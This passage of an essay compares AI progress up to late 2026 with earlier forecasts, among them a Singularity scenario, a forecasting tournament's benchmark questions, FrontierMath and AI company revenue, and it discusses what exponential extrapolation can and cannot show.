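Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. He cites an estimate from the scenario's own blog that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

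If the overall pace stayed the same, the scenario's superhuman programmer, due by April 2027, would arrive between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. A somewhat late arrival is roughly what the authors should have expected, because they described the single course of events they thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

This is a good record, but it is little evidence for or against the Singularity. The predictions scored so far all cover the period when people still do most of the research and AI improves along fairly ordinary trends. In the scenario, the feedback loop takes over only after April 2027. Someone who thought the second half absurd could have written the first half by extending the trends of 2024, and would have the same score.

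### The forecasters who expected less

Forecasters who did not expect a Singularity have mostly done worse on AI, and their errors have nearly always been in the same direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in AI or other fields and others superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, four of which concerned AI benchmarks or competitions.

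| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A standard penalty for such forecasts is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst score. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters score 0.95 and the experts 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One miss is weak evidence, since an event given a 2.3% chance does sometimes happen, but four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck.

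The experts may have forecast AI better than the superforecasters partly because they were more optimistic about technology in general. Experts who tend to expect fast progress in their own field will look accurate whenever that field moves fast. Both groups expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

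Todd covers the next 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He also includes his own forecasts, two of which were badly wrong.

One of his forecasts concerned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast had been higher than most.

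In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In September 2026 an OpenAI system produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Li and colleagues report that the institute described the Millennium problem on those equations as apparently settled, though its formal evaluation will take time. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a success by the end of 2027. The expert panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. An early success suggests that the panel put too little probability on the first few years, though it does not make the forecast wrong.

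In a forecast outside mathematics, superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. It passed $100 billion by July.

Prominent optimists have missed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks high-profile public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as failures. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Because the site selects bold predictions, its 20% success rate doesn't describe optimists in general. Todd's rule of thumb seems fairer. When a company leader says six months, he expects six to eighteen. Forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue, but most rightly expected it to have little effect on economic growth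 or employment by now.

### What the comparison can show

These results are strong evidence against a slowdown but weaker evidence for the Singularity, because progress on a steep enough ordinary exponential would also have exceeded most of the forecasts. Todd explains his early mistakes this way. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would stay on the faster trend or return to the old one. He often guessed halfway between the two, and progress stayed on the faster trend. He adds that he gave too little weight to further acceleration, so the exponential may not be the whole explanation.

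Scores on the FrontierMath benchmark show how much a simple extrapolation can depend on its starting point. The extrapolation here uses the odds of solving a problem, because a percentage can't grow exponentially for long. Just before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best score was 2%, and a year later it was about 41%, so the odds had grown 34-fold. At that rate the score would have reached 91% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. Starting from o3's own score of 24% would have given a prediction of only 55%, because the odds only doubled from there in 2025.

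Exponential extrapolation has worked less well for revenue. According to Epoch AI, the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, to $30.4 billion. At the same growth rate, it would have reached about $76 billion by the end of July 2026 and $146 billion by December. The December figure is higher than the superforecasters' $90 billion, but the two largest companies alone had already passed $100 billion in July, so a steeper curve would have been more accurate so far. However, Todd thinks his own steeper forecast, $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of the year, may prove too high.

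A fair test of the Singularity as a forecasting tool would have some people use it and others extend simple trends to answer the same questions. The tournament and Epoch AI's survey each did only part of this. In the tournament, a simple rule that extended current trends did better than the typical individual forecaster, and even the median of all the forecasts did not clearly beat it. That result covers all 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so it might not hold for AI alone. Also, most of the forecasters who did worse than the rule did not believe in a Singularity.

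In Epoch AI's survey, forecasters who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 made higher forecasts for AI benchmarks in 2025 than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. For the whole sample, the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, 7 percentage points too high on one coding benchmark, and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Answering later helped. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that people who answered before o3 gave a median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 beat a year early.

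People can expect human-level AI soon without using a singular curve. Epoch AI came closest to comparing the curves themselves when it tested them on capability data. It found no need for a hyperbola, but it tested forecasts only six months ahead. In von Foerster's case, the hyperbola and the exponential both looked tolerable for three decades, so a comparison for AI would need forecasts several doublings ahead, scored on growth rate as well as level.
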